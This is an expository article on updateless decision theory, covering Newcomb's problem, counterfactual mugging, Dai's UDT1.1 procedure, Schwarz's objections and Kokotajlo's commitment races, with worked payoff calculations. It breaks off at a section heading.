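# Updateless decision theory: commitment races and the attempt to combine it with AIXI

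## Policies, predictions and commitments: the background

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a complete plan of action before it observes anything, then follows that plan whatever it observes. Decision theory is the part of philosophy and economics that deals with choice under uncertainty. Most decision theorists have the agent revise its beliefs after an observation and then pick the action that looks best. The two procedures lead to the same behaviour in ordinary situations, but not when someone else can predict what the agent would do and acts on that prediction. The agent's readiness to act in a certain way then affects what others do, even if the occasion to act never arises. The theory dates from 2009, and most of the work on it has appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, rather than in academic journals.

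### Expected utility, priors and policies

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An action usually has several possible outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed. Suppose that passing has a utility of 10 for him, that the effort of studying lowers his utility by 2, and that he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

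An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account. Suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white balls. The agent's prior probability that the second ball is red is 1/2. If the first ball turns out to be red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent changes this probability to 4/9. An agent updates when it replaces its prior with probabilities conditional on what it has observed.

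A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every sequence of observations an agent might receive. An agent that updates can instead make each decision as it comes up. If there are *n* possible observations and *k* actions available after each, there are *kⁿ* policies, so two observations and two actions give four policies.

An agent that chooses its policy by the prior can still use evidence. Dai (2009) showed this with the urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that founded UDT. Before each draw, his agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a score that on average rewards accurate probabilities. The plan with the best average score by the prior is to state the proportion of red balls left, as an updating agent would: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. The agent's answers therefore depend on what it has seen, even though it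 chose the plan using only the prior.

### Newcomb's problem

In the student's calculation, the probability of passing depended on what he did, and philosophers disagree about what "depended" should mean. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by what one should expect on learning that one had taken them, while causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what they cause. The choice between them makes no difference for the student, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it.

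Robert Nozick published a case in 1969 in which it does make a difference, and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor predicted that the agent would take both. By the time the agent chooses, the prediction has been made and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

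Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. By EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these sums she would do so for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05 per cent. The causal decision theorist reasons that her choice cannot change what is in the box. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any *q*, so she takes both.

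The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this odd problem rewards irrationality. Howard Sobel has argued that taking both boxes is rational even if the predictor is perfect, because an agent who gets the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Two players of a prisoner's dilemma who know that they think alike face a more realistic version of Newcomb's problem, because each player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates but has no influence on it.

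The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a compromise. A causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate, ahead of time, a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes the predictor to put the million there, while maintaining that the act of taking one box is irrational. Defenders of UDT accept the first claim and reject the second. They hold that the right act is the one the best policy contains, so once the agent has found that policy, there is no separate question about the act.

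### Why a commitment can pay

Predictors in thought experiments reward dispositions by stipulation. In games between ordinary players the reward comes from the other player's self-interest, and the standard illustration is Chicken. Alice and Bob drive straight at each other, and each can either dare (keep going) or swerve. Let the payoffs for the driver who picks the row be these:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
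|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | between −1 and 0 | −1 |

Neither action is always best, so each driver's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A driver should dare if the other is going to swerve, and should swerve if the other is going to dare, accepting −1 to avoid −10.

Now suppose Alice locks her steering wheel in the straight-ahead position and Bob sees her do it. He can dare and get −10 or swerve and get −1, so he swerves, and Alice gets 0. She gained by giving up the option to swerve. A commitment is a choice that fixes later actions and that the agent will not reverse. Alice's commitment helps her only if Bob learns of it in time and is still free to react. If he has already locked his own wheel, both get −10. Bob can also lock his wheel to make Alice swerve, so each has a reason to commit first, and the result is a commitment race.

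The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that being obviously and unalterably rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a story that Derek Parfit based on this remark. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway to get rid of witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and invites the robber to shoot. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come.

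Most commitment devices are more ordinary. A worker who keeps failing to save can join a pension scheme with a penalty for withdrawal, or promise a friend that she will pay in every month. All these devices change the later choice by removing an option, penalising it or impairing the chooser. An updateless agent is meant to get the same benefit without any device. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with a different Alice and Bob. Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only add to her loss, so under CDT she should let the matter drop. If Bob can foresee that, the threat won't deter him.

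If Alice were someone who always retaliates, Bob would leave her property alone. Game theorists agree that this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. But they usually reject it because they require subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must remain a best reply at every point the game could reach, even those it never does reach. UDT drops this requirement, and Alice compares whole policies. Suppose she loses 1 from a theft and another 4 if she retaliates, and Bob is sure to steal from anyone who doesn't retaliate. If he steals from retaliators with probability *p*, her expected loss is 5*p* with a policy of retaliation and 1 without it. Retaliation is therefore the better policy when *p* is below 0.2.

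That estimate comes from Alice's prior. If threats do not in fact deter Bob, she will keep retaliating even though it leaves her worse off and protects nothing.

### Three ways of planning over time

The theory of dynamic choice has long studied the gap between a good plan and a good act at the time of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through the standard example, Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses would most like to sail past their island unbound, hear the song and go home, but the song will make him want to stay.

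A naive or myopic chooser adopts whichever plan looks best to him now, and chooses afresh at each later moment. A naive Ulysses, for example, sails past the Sirens unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will want at each later point and rules out the plans he would abandon, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast and reaches Ithaca, though with some humiliation. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, credits this distinction to an article by the economist Robert Strotz. McClennen himself defended a third approach, resolute choice, in which the agent carries out the plan it originally judged best, even where a fresh choice would favour something else.

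Ulysses is a poor test of resolute choice because the song changes what he values. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle avoids this problem. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing left to gain from drinking. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will not drink, so she cannot sincerely intend to, and she gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that she is rational to drink, because they think the rational way to deliberate is the one that best serves an agent's concerns overall, and always taking the best remaining act serves them badly here. Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible and count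 it against the theory.

The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is about what preference means. If the agent prefers, all things considered, not to drink, it is hard to see what choosing to drink could amount to. If she drinks because she cares about keeping to her plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is following her preferences after all. If she is not free to choose in the afternoon, the problem is a different one. The dispute rests on an assumption called separability, which sophisticated choosers accept: an agent should judge a later choice only by what still lies ahead of it. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, gives up separability and defends a procedure between sophisticated and resolute choice that he calls wise choice.

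Separability also matters to the best-known argument for updating. Brian Skyrms showed in 1993 that if an agent plans by sophisticated choice and intends to revise its probabilities in any way other than by conditioning on the evidence, a series of decisions can be constructed in which its choices guarantee a loss. The proof does not apply to an updateless agent, because that agent never makes the later choices afresh. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, so no other available policy is certain, under that prior, to do better.

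### Where the updateless rule came from

UDT closely resembles resolute choice but goes much further, because the agent also honours plans that it never actually made. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) described the case that prompted this extension. Omega, a completely honest predictor, tells someone that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the person would hand over the $100 after tails. A policy of paying has the higher expected value before the toss, even though paying after tails is simply a loss. The person could not have committed beforehand, because he first heard of the game after the coin had landed. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007, from conversations with Joshua Von Korff.

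On the usual reading of the case, as given on LessWrong, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay once they know that the coin fell tails. Yet an EDT agent would commit to paying if it could do so before seeing the coin, and so would a CDT agent if it could do so before Omega examined it to make the prediction. A UDT agent is supposed to behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having had to think of them all in advance.

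Dai's post followed in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong that February, had talked of a "timeless decision theory" but not yet published it, and Dai set out to build an alternative from ideas then under discussion on the forum. He asked the reader to imagine being a program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The program considers what would follow from each possible output to that input in every world that contains the program. It then returns the output whose consequences it prefers over all those worlds together, including the ones its input seems to rule out. Dai did not specify a central part of the proposal, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would judge what follows from an output when the agent cannot calculate it outright.

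The name "updateless" came later. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai had sent an early version of the idea to a mailing list in 2006, and in February 2010 he corrected the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once instead of choosing an output for each input separately. "UDT" now usually refers to this corrected version, UDT 1.1. Since 2023, Martín Soto, Abram Demski and others have focused less on whether an agent should honour the commitments it would have made than on how early it should make them and what it should do when it later thinks of something its prior left out.

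## How to compute an updateless policy

An updateless agent does nearly all its work before it looks at what it has observed. Dai described the procedure in words and fragments of program code, and McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it out formally. In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. List the ways the world might run from beginning to end. Each is a history, *E*, with a utility *U(E)*.
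2. List the policies the agent might be following, written as input-output mappings, *f*.
3. For every *f* and *E*, estimate *M(f, E)*, the probability that *E* would be the history if the agent's algorithm implemented *f*. For any one *f*, these probabilities add up to 1.
4. Compute the expected utility of each mapping: *EU(f)* = Σ *M(f, E)* × *U(E)*, summing over all histories *E*.
5. Pick the mapping with the highest expected utility, *f\**.
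6. On receiving an input *X*, return *f\*(X)*.

The input *X* plays no part until the last step. An agent that remembers *f\** never has to calculate an expected utility again.

The prior enters the formula through the utility function *U*. Dai models the world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. If the agent doesn't know which program its world is, it lists several, and a "history" *E* contains one run of each. If the agent's preferences about one possible world don't depend on what happens in another, it can give each program a probability. *U(E)* is then the sum of the utilities of the runs, each multiplied by the prior probability of its program.

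### Counterfactual mugging, step by step

In Nesov's case there are two possible worlds, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The agent has a choice to make only on the input "tails, and Omega asks for $100", so there are two mappings, pay and refuse. In the heads-world it either receives $10,000 or does not, and in the tails-world it either loses $100 or does not. That makes four histories. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility and Omega never errs, the sums are these:

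| Heads-world | Tails-world | *U(E)* | *M*(pay, *E*) | *M*(refuse, *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | 1 | 0 |
| +10,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −100 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*EU*(pay) is 4,950 and *EU*(refuse) is 0, so *f\** is to pay. The most attractive history is the second, in which the agent would keep its $100 after tails and still collect after heads, but neither mapping leads to it. An agent that updates after seeing tails instead sets the probability of heads to zero and compares −100 with 0.

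Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is imperfect or the coin is biased. With a fair coin and an Omega that predicts correctly with probability *a*, paying is worth 5,000*a* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *a*), so paying is better whenever *a* exceeds 0.505. With a perfect Omega, paying is better whenever the prior probability of heads exceeds 1/101, or about one per cent.

The prior must also cover other predictors. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so the agent should pay only if *p* is below about a third. It should follow that policy even after learning that it has met Omega.

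In everyday problems, an updateless agent acts just as if it had updated. As Dai pointed out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, many of the worlds on the list never give the agent the input *X*, and nothing in them depends on how it would respond to *X*. These worlds contribute the same amount whatever the agent does on that input, so it can leave them out of the comparison. The heads-world has to stay in because it contains Omega, who works out what the agent would do after tails.

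### What M has to do

The arithmetic is easy once someone has filled in the columns for *M*. This function is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified.

An agent can easily trace how its choice affects a program that calls its algorithm as a subroutine, because the program receives whatever output the algorithm returns. But a predictor may use a different program that gives the same answers as the agent's, either always or only on some inputs. Dai held that the agent's choice also determines what these programs do, because they are logically related to the agent's own. To take this into account, the agent has to recognise the relation, which it generally can't be certain of. Dai regarded even using expected utility under this kind of uncertainty as a placeholder until someone found the right method.

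The formula can yield any recommendation, depending on the choice of *M*. In Newcomb's problem, suppose *M* gives the million the same probability *q* whichever mapping the agent implements. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, as it does in causal decision theory. For UDT to recommend taking only one box, *M* must link the prediction to the mapping. The formula does not determine whether *M* should do so, and therefore does not settle the old dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

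The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also raised a logical difficulty for functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An agent that follows FDT asks what would happen if FDT itself recommended one act or another in the problem at hand. What FDT recommends is a mathematical fact, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observed that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. From the false supposition that it recommends taking two, one can derive that the opaque box is empty and also that it holds a million dollars. Schwarz also doubted that an agent's probabilities could stay coherent under such a supposition, since the agent would remain certain of elementary arithmetic that entails the supposition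 is false.

UDT inherits this difficulty. The agent's algorithm implements only one mapping, but *M* has to assign sensible probabilities to what would happen if the algorithm implemented each of the others, and deduction alone can't provide them. McAllister's wording suggests a way around this, since his agent lists the mappings that, for all it knows, it may be implementing. An agent that has not yet worked out its own choice can treat each of these mappings as an open possibility. This approach requires a theory of uncertainty about the results of one's own calculations.

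Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that the theory gives a different answer to one problem, we may hold its answers to other problems fixed. This question is easier for UDT1.1 because the agent supposes a whole mapping at a time, which already includes its answer to every input. It remains open how far the agent should adjust, in the supposition, the behaviour of other agents whose algorithms resemble its own.

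Even given *M*, there are far too many mappings to search. Ten yes-or-no observations make 1,024 possible inputs, and with two outputs for each there are 2¹⁰²⁴ mappings, a number with 309 digits. Dai described an exhaustive search only for simplicity. As a rough substitute for his urn problem, he suggested generating many random mappings, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best.

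### The flaw in the first version

In the 2009 version, now called UDT1, the agent looked only for the best output for the input it had received and had no list of mappings. It used a function *M(X, Y, E)* to estimate the probability of each history if it returned output *Y* on input *X*. Dai assumed that the best outputs for each input would together make up the best policy.

In February 2010 he described a case in which they do not. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

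Copy 1 runs UDT1 and must estimate what its choice implies about copy 2's. If it concludes that copy 2 will choose the same option, both options look worthless. Copy 2 reasons identically, so they do choose the same option and get nothing. If copy 1 instead concludes that copy 2 will choose the opposite option, A and B each look worth $10. Copy 1 must break the tie somehow, such as by taking the first option on the list, and picks A. Copy 2 runs the same algorithm, so it also picks A, and they again get nothing.

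A UDT1.1 agent sets its number aside and compares the four mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, but this now does no harm because both copies break the tie in the same way. They both choose, say, the third row, and only afterward look at their numbers. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B.

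A UDT1 agent can fail even when its copies should all act alike. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it gives in a simulation where the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent thinks that its counterpart would say "$10" with probability *r*, regardless of its own answer. Asking for $10 is then worth 10*r* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*), so the agent asks for $10 if *r* is above 2/3. A UDT1.1 agent adopts the mapping "ask for $20 either way" because that mapping is worth $20.

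A better *M* could fix UDT1. In the case of the numbered copies, suppose *M* assigns probability 1 to copy 2 choosing B when the input is 1, and probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A when the input is 2. Each copy then makes the right choice, and both predictions are correct. But whoever writes that *M* must already have decided which copy does what, which is the problem the agent was meant to solve. UDT1.1 makes that decision part of the procedure.

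The repair relies on both copies having the same algorithm and preferences, so that each can be sure the other has picked the same mapping. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical relations is not enough to coordinate two copies of one agent, it may well not be enough to bring different agents to a fair outcome.

### Why the agent needs no commitment device

Nesov mentioned an ordinary way to commit to paying Omega, which is to sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if one refuses to hand over the $100. If the coin lands tails, paying is then cheaper than refusing. But the person in his story hears of the game too late to sign such a contract.

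A UDT1.1 agent gets the same result without a contract. It calculates *f\** without using its input, so it gets the same answer whether it does this before the toss, after it, or when Omega asks for payment, and it therefore does what it would have committed to.

An updateless agent can refuse blackmail in this way. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 to keep a secret, and exposure would cost the victim the equivalent of $1,000. Once the threat has arrived, paying saves $900 if the blackmailer is sure to carry it out. But she prefers to threaten people who will pay. Suppose she threatens a person with probability 0.5 if their policy is to pay, and with probability 0.01 if their policy is to refuse. The policy of paying then has an expected cost of $50 and the policy of refusing $10, so the updateless agent refuses.

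Which policy is better depends on those two probabilities. With these stakes, refusing is better only if it makes a threat less than a tenth as likely as it would be under a policy of paying. If the blackmailer threatens everyone, whether or not they would pay, the updateless agent pays. A blackmailer who knows this gains by committing to threaten everyone.

### The objection from known loss

Schwarz objects that such an agent gives up something valuable for nothing. In his version, the victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not infallibly, so even someone who would refuse may receive a threat. The victim is also certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing would earn her no useful reputation. FDT says she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because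 she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Defenders of FDT say that its followers do better, but Schwarz replies that this depends on who is being compared. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. Refusers do better only if the comparison also includes people who were never threatened. That is the right comparison for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, and Schwarz accepts that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT. But the engineer could instead build a causal decision theorist with so much pride that she would rather see herself and the blackmailer both ruined than submit. This agent also deters blackmail, and by her own standards she loses nothing by refusing.

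A reader of Schwarz's post answered that the unlucky refuser hardly matters. She cannot exist if the predictor is perfect, and she is rare if it is merely good, so refusers still do better on average. Schwarz responded that he had meant fallible predictors from the start and that the average is the wrong test. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". The main disagreement is over that last condition. An updateless agent's policy often affects how its problems come about, so ignoring their origin leaves out part of what the policy does.

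One variant of counterfactual mugging challenges Schwarz's side because it has no unlucky branch. Omega tosses the coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money had the coin landed the other way. An agent with a policy of paying ends up with $9,900 either way. An agent that refuses because the other outcome is no longer possible always ends up with nothing. Paying is still a known loss of $100, since the $10,000 does not depend on it, but here the agents who pay end up richer every time.

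Schwarz describes a case that counts against updatelessness. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Had FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and lives a worse life than a causal decision theorist in his position. A UDT agent would do the same if its *M* treated the father's decision as the output of the same algorithm and its prior left open whether it would ever be born. It is much harder to see what the man gains by refusing to update on his own existence than what an agent gains by refusing to update on a coin toss.

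Another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that the person facing the threat can't tell whether she is real. She may be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's reasoning, in which case her refusal prevents the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, but that certainty is open to question if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of him. Dxu's reply is then weaker support for updatelessness than it seems, because, as LessWrong's account of UDT notes, agents that follow CDT or EDT can also reach the updateless answer if they think they might be inside the simulation. Such an agent refuses because of its beliefs about where it is, so it doesn't need to be updateless.

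Another proposal is to present UDT and FDT as theories of commitment rather than theories of rational choice. Nearly everyone agrees that it would pay to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. One can generalise this into a resolution always to do what it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this resolution acts as an FDT agent would, but need not claim that the act is rational when the time comes. She can agree with Schwarz that the act is a pure loss, and regard it as honouring her earlier commitment.

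The hardest test for this reading is a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, simplified here. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor left the left-hand box empty if it predicted that she would take that box on seeing a bomb in it. Otherwise, it put in a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes the box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees a bomb on the left. Judged from the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box anyway saves hours of cleaning at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of a horrible death, and most people run far greater risks for less. The policy therefore has her take the box with the bomb. This strikes many people as a refutation when it is described as an act of rational choice, but it is at least intelligible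 as the result of a commitment that was overwhelmingly likely to do her no harm.

The proposal resembles the causal decision theorist's compromise about Newcomb's problem, in which it is rational to acquire the disposition to one-box but not to act on it. It avoids a dispute over the word "rational" but gives up some of UDT's ambition, since Dai set out to say how an agent should decide. It also requires that people can bind themselves by resolving to do so, which is a question of psychology. It does not help with *M*, because knowing which commitment would have been good requires knowing how others would have responded to it.

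### What Dai thinks is unsolved

Dai no longer presents UDT as a solution. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track, and he listed problems it had revealed. He knew of no definitive answer to any of them.

Some problems concern what an agent values. People care about themselves in particular, and such values are called indexical because they depend on who and where one is. They cause trouble when an agent is copied. Before two copies see their numbers, neither has a reason to prefer that copy 1 get a prize, but once they see them, copy 1 has one. UDT avoids this conflict only because its utility function ranks whole histories and cannot refer to "me". Dai asks what humans should do about this, since they do seem to have indexical values. UDT also replaces questions about how likely one is to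 be a given copy with questions about how much one cares what happens to each copy. Dai is not sure that this is correct, or where such preferences would come from.

In another problem, nearly everyone in a population follows UDT or a similar theory. Suppose 99 such agents and one causal decision theorist are paired at random, without being told who is who, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The 99 do well to cooperate, since they are almost certainly facing one another, and they average about 2.97. The causal decision theorist defects and gets 5, so she has good reason not to adopt their theory. This is awkward for UDT because its defenders recommend it for its results.

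The remaining problems concern *M*. One that Dai lists is whether to define what would follow from a decision as a logical conditional or as a counterfactual about what would have been the case. It is not clear that either definition leads to reasonable decisions when built into a theory of this kind. He adds that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, so the relation between its decision and another agent's is at least a well-defined mathematical problem. People have no such access, and it is unclear how they should reason about the relation at all.

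For agents with different preferences, source code may not be enough either. Dai posed a game for two agents that are alike except in what they want. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same, both get nothing. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on which of them chose C. Dai could find no principled way for them to decide who should get the 4.

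## When to settle on a policy: how commitment races arise

A UDT agent ranks policies by its prior, so whoever designs the agent has to decide when the prior stops changing. If the agent settles on a policy after a minute's thought, it will keep following that policy even if an hour's thought would have shown it to be foolish. Letting the agent think for longer first would reduce this risk, but the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who expect to deal with one another are under pressure to settle on a policy as soon as possible. Others had discussed parts of the problem since 2009, and he set out to state it in general form.

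### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers usually do. Such an agent does not care how its present options came about, so the malice behind a threat gives it no reason to resist.

These agents threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and they yield to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who expects that handing over her lunch money once will lead to daily demands does better to refuse the first time, even if she cares only about consequences. Reputation stops restraining these agents when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones, or when nobody who might exploit the agent later will hear how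 it behaved.

When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can expect the other to give in. In Chicken, the driver who first throws out her steering wheel wins. If two agents have ten coins to divide and get nothing unless they agree, the first to commit to demanding nine leaves the other to choose between one coin and none. A threat works the same way, unless the intended victim has already committed to not giving in. If the two agents are exactly alike, only the order of their commitments decides who gains.

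Playing the game many times need not remove the advantage of committing first. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, which holds that in a repeated game whose players care enough about later rounds, almost any division that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be stable, because each can punish the other for departing from it. Suppose Alice and Bob divide ten coins every day, and Alice commits to refusing every division from then on if Bob ever asks for more than one coin. Bob gets one coin a day if he accepts this and none if he asks for more. The theorem proves only that a lopsided division can last once both players expect it, not that the first to commit can choose the division.

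### What it means to be first

An agent commits "first" if it chooses before it learns what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. Kokotajlo pictures each agent as moving along its own timeline, learning about others and making choices. At each point, the agent yields to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

Suppose Bob has to set his steering on Monday and Alice hers on Friday. On Sunday, Bob studies a copy of Alice's program and finds that it will lock her wheel straight ahead whatever he does, so he sets his own to swerve. Alice wins even though she acts four days after Bob, because he learned of her commitment before making his own, and her program did not depend on his.

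Agents that can examine one another's programs can race without exchanging a message, because an agent that calculates what another program will do learns of its commitments as if it had watched them being made. An agent can therefore fall behind by thinking. Kokotajlo is especially concerned about acausal bargaining, in which agents that cannot communicate or affect one another each work out what the others would do and adjust to it. Each agent's reasoning is then open to the others, so bluffing is impossible, and in his view there is constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

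### Many commitments at once

Becoming updateless, as Kokotajlo puts it, "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once", because the policy includes an answer to every threat, offer and demand the agent might receive. These answers depend on what the agent believed when it settled on the policy. The blackmail victim described earlier refused to pay because she expected that a policy of refusal would deter threats. If she finds out an hour later that the blackmailers in her town threaten everyone, whether or not they would pay, she will keep refusing, and lose the equivalent of $1,000 each time to save $100.

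A consequentialist nevertheless has a strong incentive to become updateless early. Once others can tell that it will no longer yield to new threats, they have less reason to threaten it. This may not take the agent out of the race altogether. No real agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows, so it still has to decide how much game theory to study, and how many other programs to analyze, before it chooses a policy. More study makes for a better policy, but also makes the agent more likely to discover someone else's commitment and give way to it.

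When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. By the time he wrote his post, he was glad that he had not been able to bind himself to that.

### A race with numbers

The following race is an illustration and does not come from Kokotajlo's post, which contains no calculations. Alice and Bob are about to play Chicken. Each decides, without knowing what the other has decided, whether to commit to daring or to wait. If only one of them commits, the other sees it in time and swerves. If both wait, they toss a coin for who dares, which is worth −0.5 to each on average. The payoffs for the driver who picks the row are these:

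| | The other waits | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0 | −10 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will commit with probability *p*. Committing is worth −10*p* to her, and waiting is worth −*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = −0.5 − 0.5*p*. Committing is better when 9.5*p* is less than 0.5, which means *p* is below 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent.

If Alice puts *p* at 3 per cent, she loses 0.3 on average by committing and 0.515 by waiting, so she commits. If Bob thinks the same about her, he commits too, and both get −10. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but each wrongly expected the other to be cautious, and that expectation led both to commit.

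Alice might reason a step further. If Bob thinks she is unlikely to commit, he will commit, so she should wait. But if Bob reasons the same way, both wait, and each could have got 0 instead of −0.5 by committing. Another step of reasoning therefore leads them back to committing, and nothing in the game determines where they should stop.

In the only stable case where both drivers behave alike, each commits with probability 1/19, and neither can gain by changing. They crash in one race out of 361, and their average payoff is about −0.53, slightly worse than if both had waited. So a race is not very dangerous for drivers who estimate each other correctly, and the danger comes from committing before they know enough to do so.

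A heavier penalty for crashing makes each driver more careful. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead of −10, committing is better in expectation only when *p* is below 1/199. But a driver that is confident enough will still commit, and if it is wrong, the crash is ten times as bad.

Economists have studied similar games. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) considered two players who can both commit before a game starts, with neither getting to go first. They found that if each player can only commit to a single action or stay completely flexible, the possible outcomes are the equilibria of the original game and some of those that arise when one player leads and the other follows. In Chicken, the outcome in which one driver dares and the other swerves fits both descriptions. A crash is not an equilibrium of this kind, because in an equilibrium each player correctly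 anticipates what the other does. The detailed results in *Bilateral Commitment* are for actions on a continuous scale, such as a tax rate, so they are only a parallel to the race above. Kokotajlo worries about agents that have not yet reached an equilibrium and can no longer change course when they discover this.

Even players who anticipate each other correctly may end up in conflict if commitments can fail. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the economists Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that two sides may be unable to avoid aggressive, incompatible attempts at commitment if they can make these attempts only before they negotiate and cannot be sure of success. To see why, suppose each agent in the ten coins example can try to commit to demanding nine, each attempt succeeds half the time, and the agents split the coins evenly if both attempts fail.

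Alice is sure that Bob will try to commit. If her own attempt succeeds, she gets nothing if Bob's also succeeds and nine coins if his fails, an average of 4.5. If her attempt fails or she doesn't make one, she gets one coin if Bob's succeeds and five if it fails, an average of 3. So she should try to commit, and Bob should try for the same reason. They then deadlock a quarter of the time and average 3.75 coins each. If neither had tried, they would have had five each.

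### Less time to think

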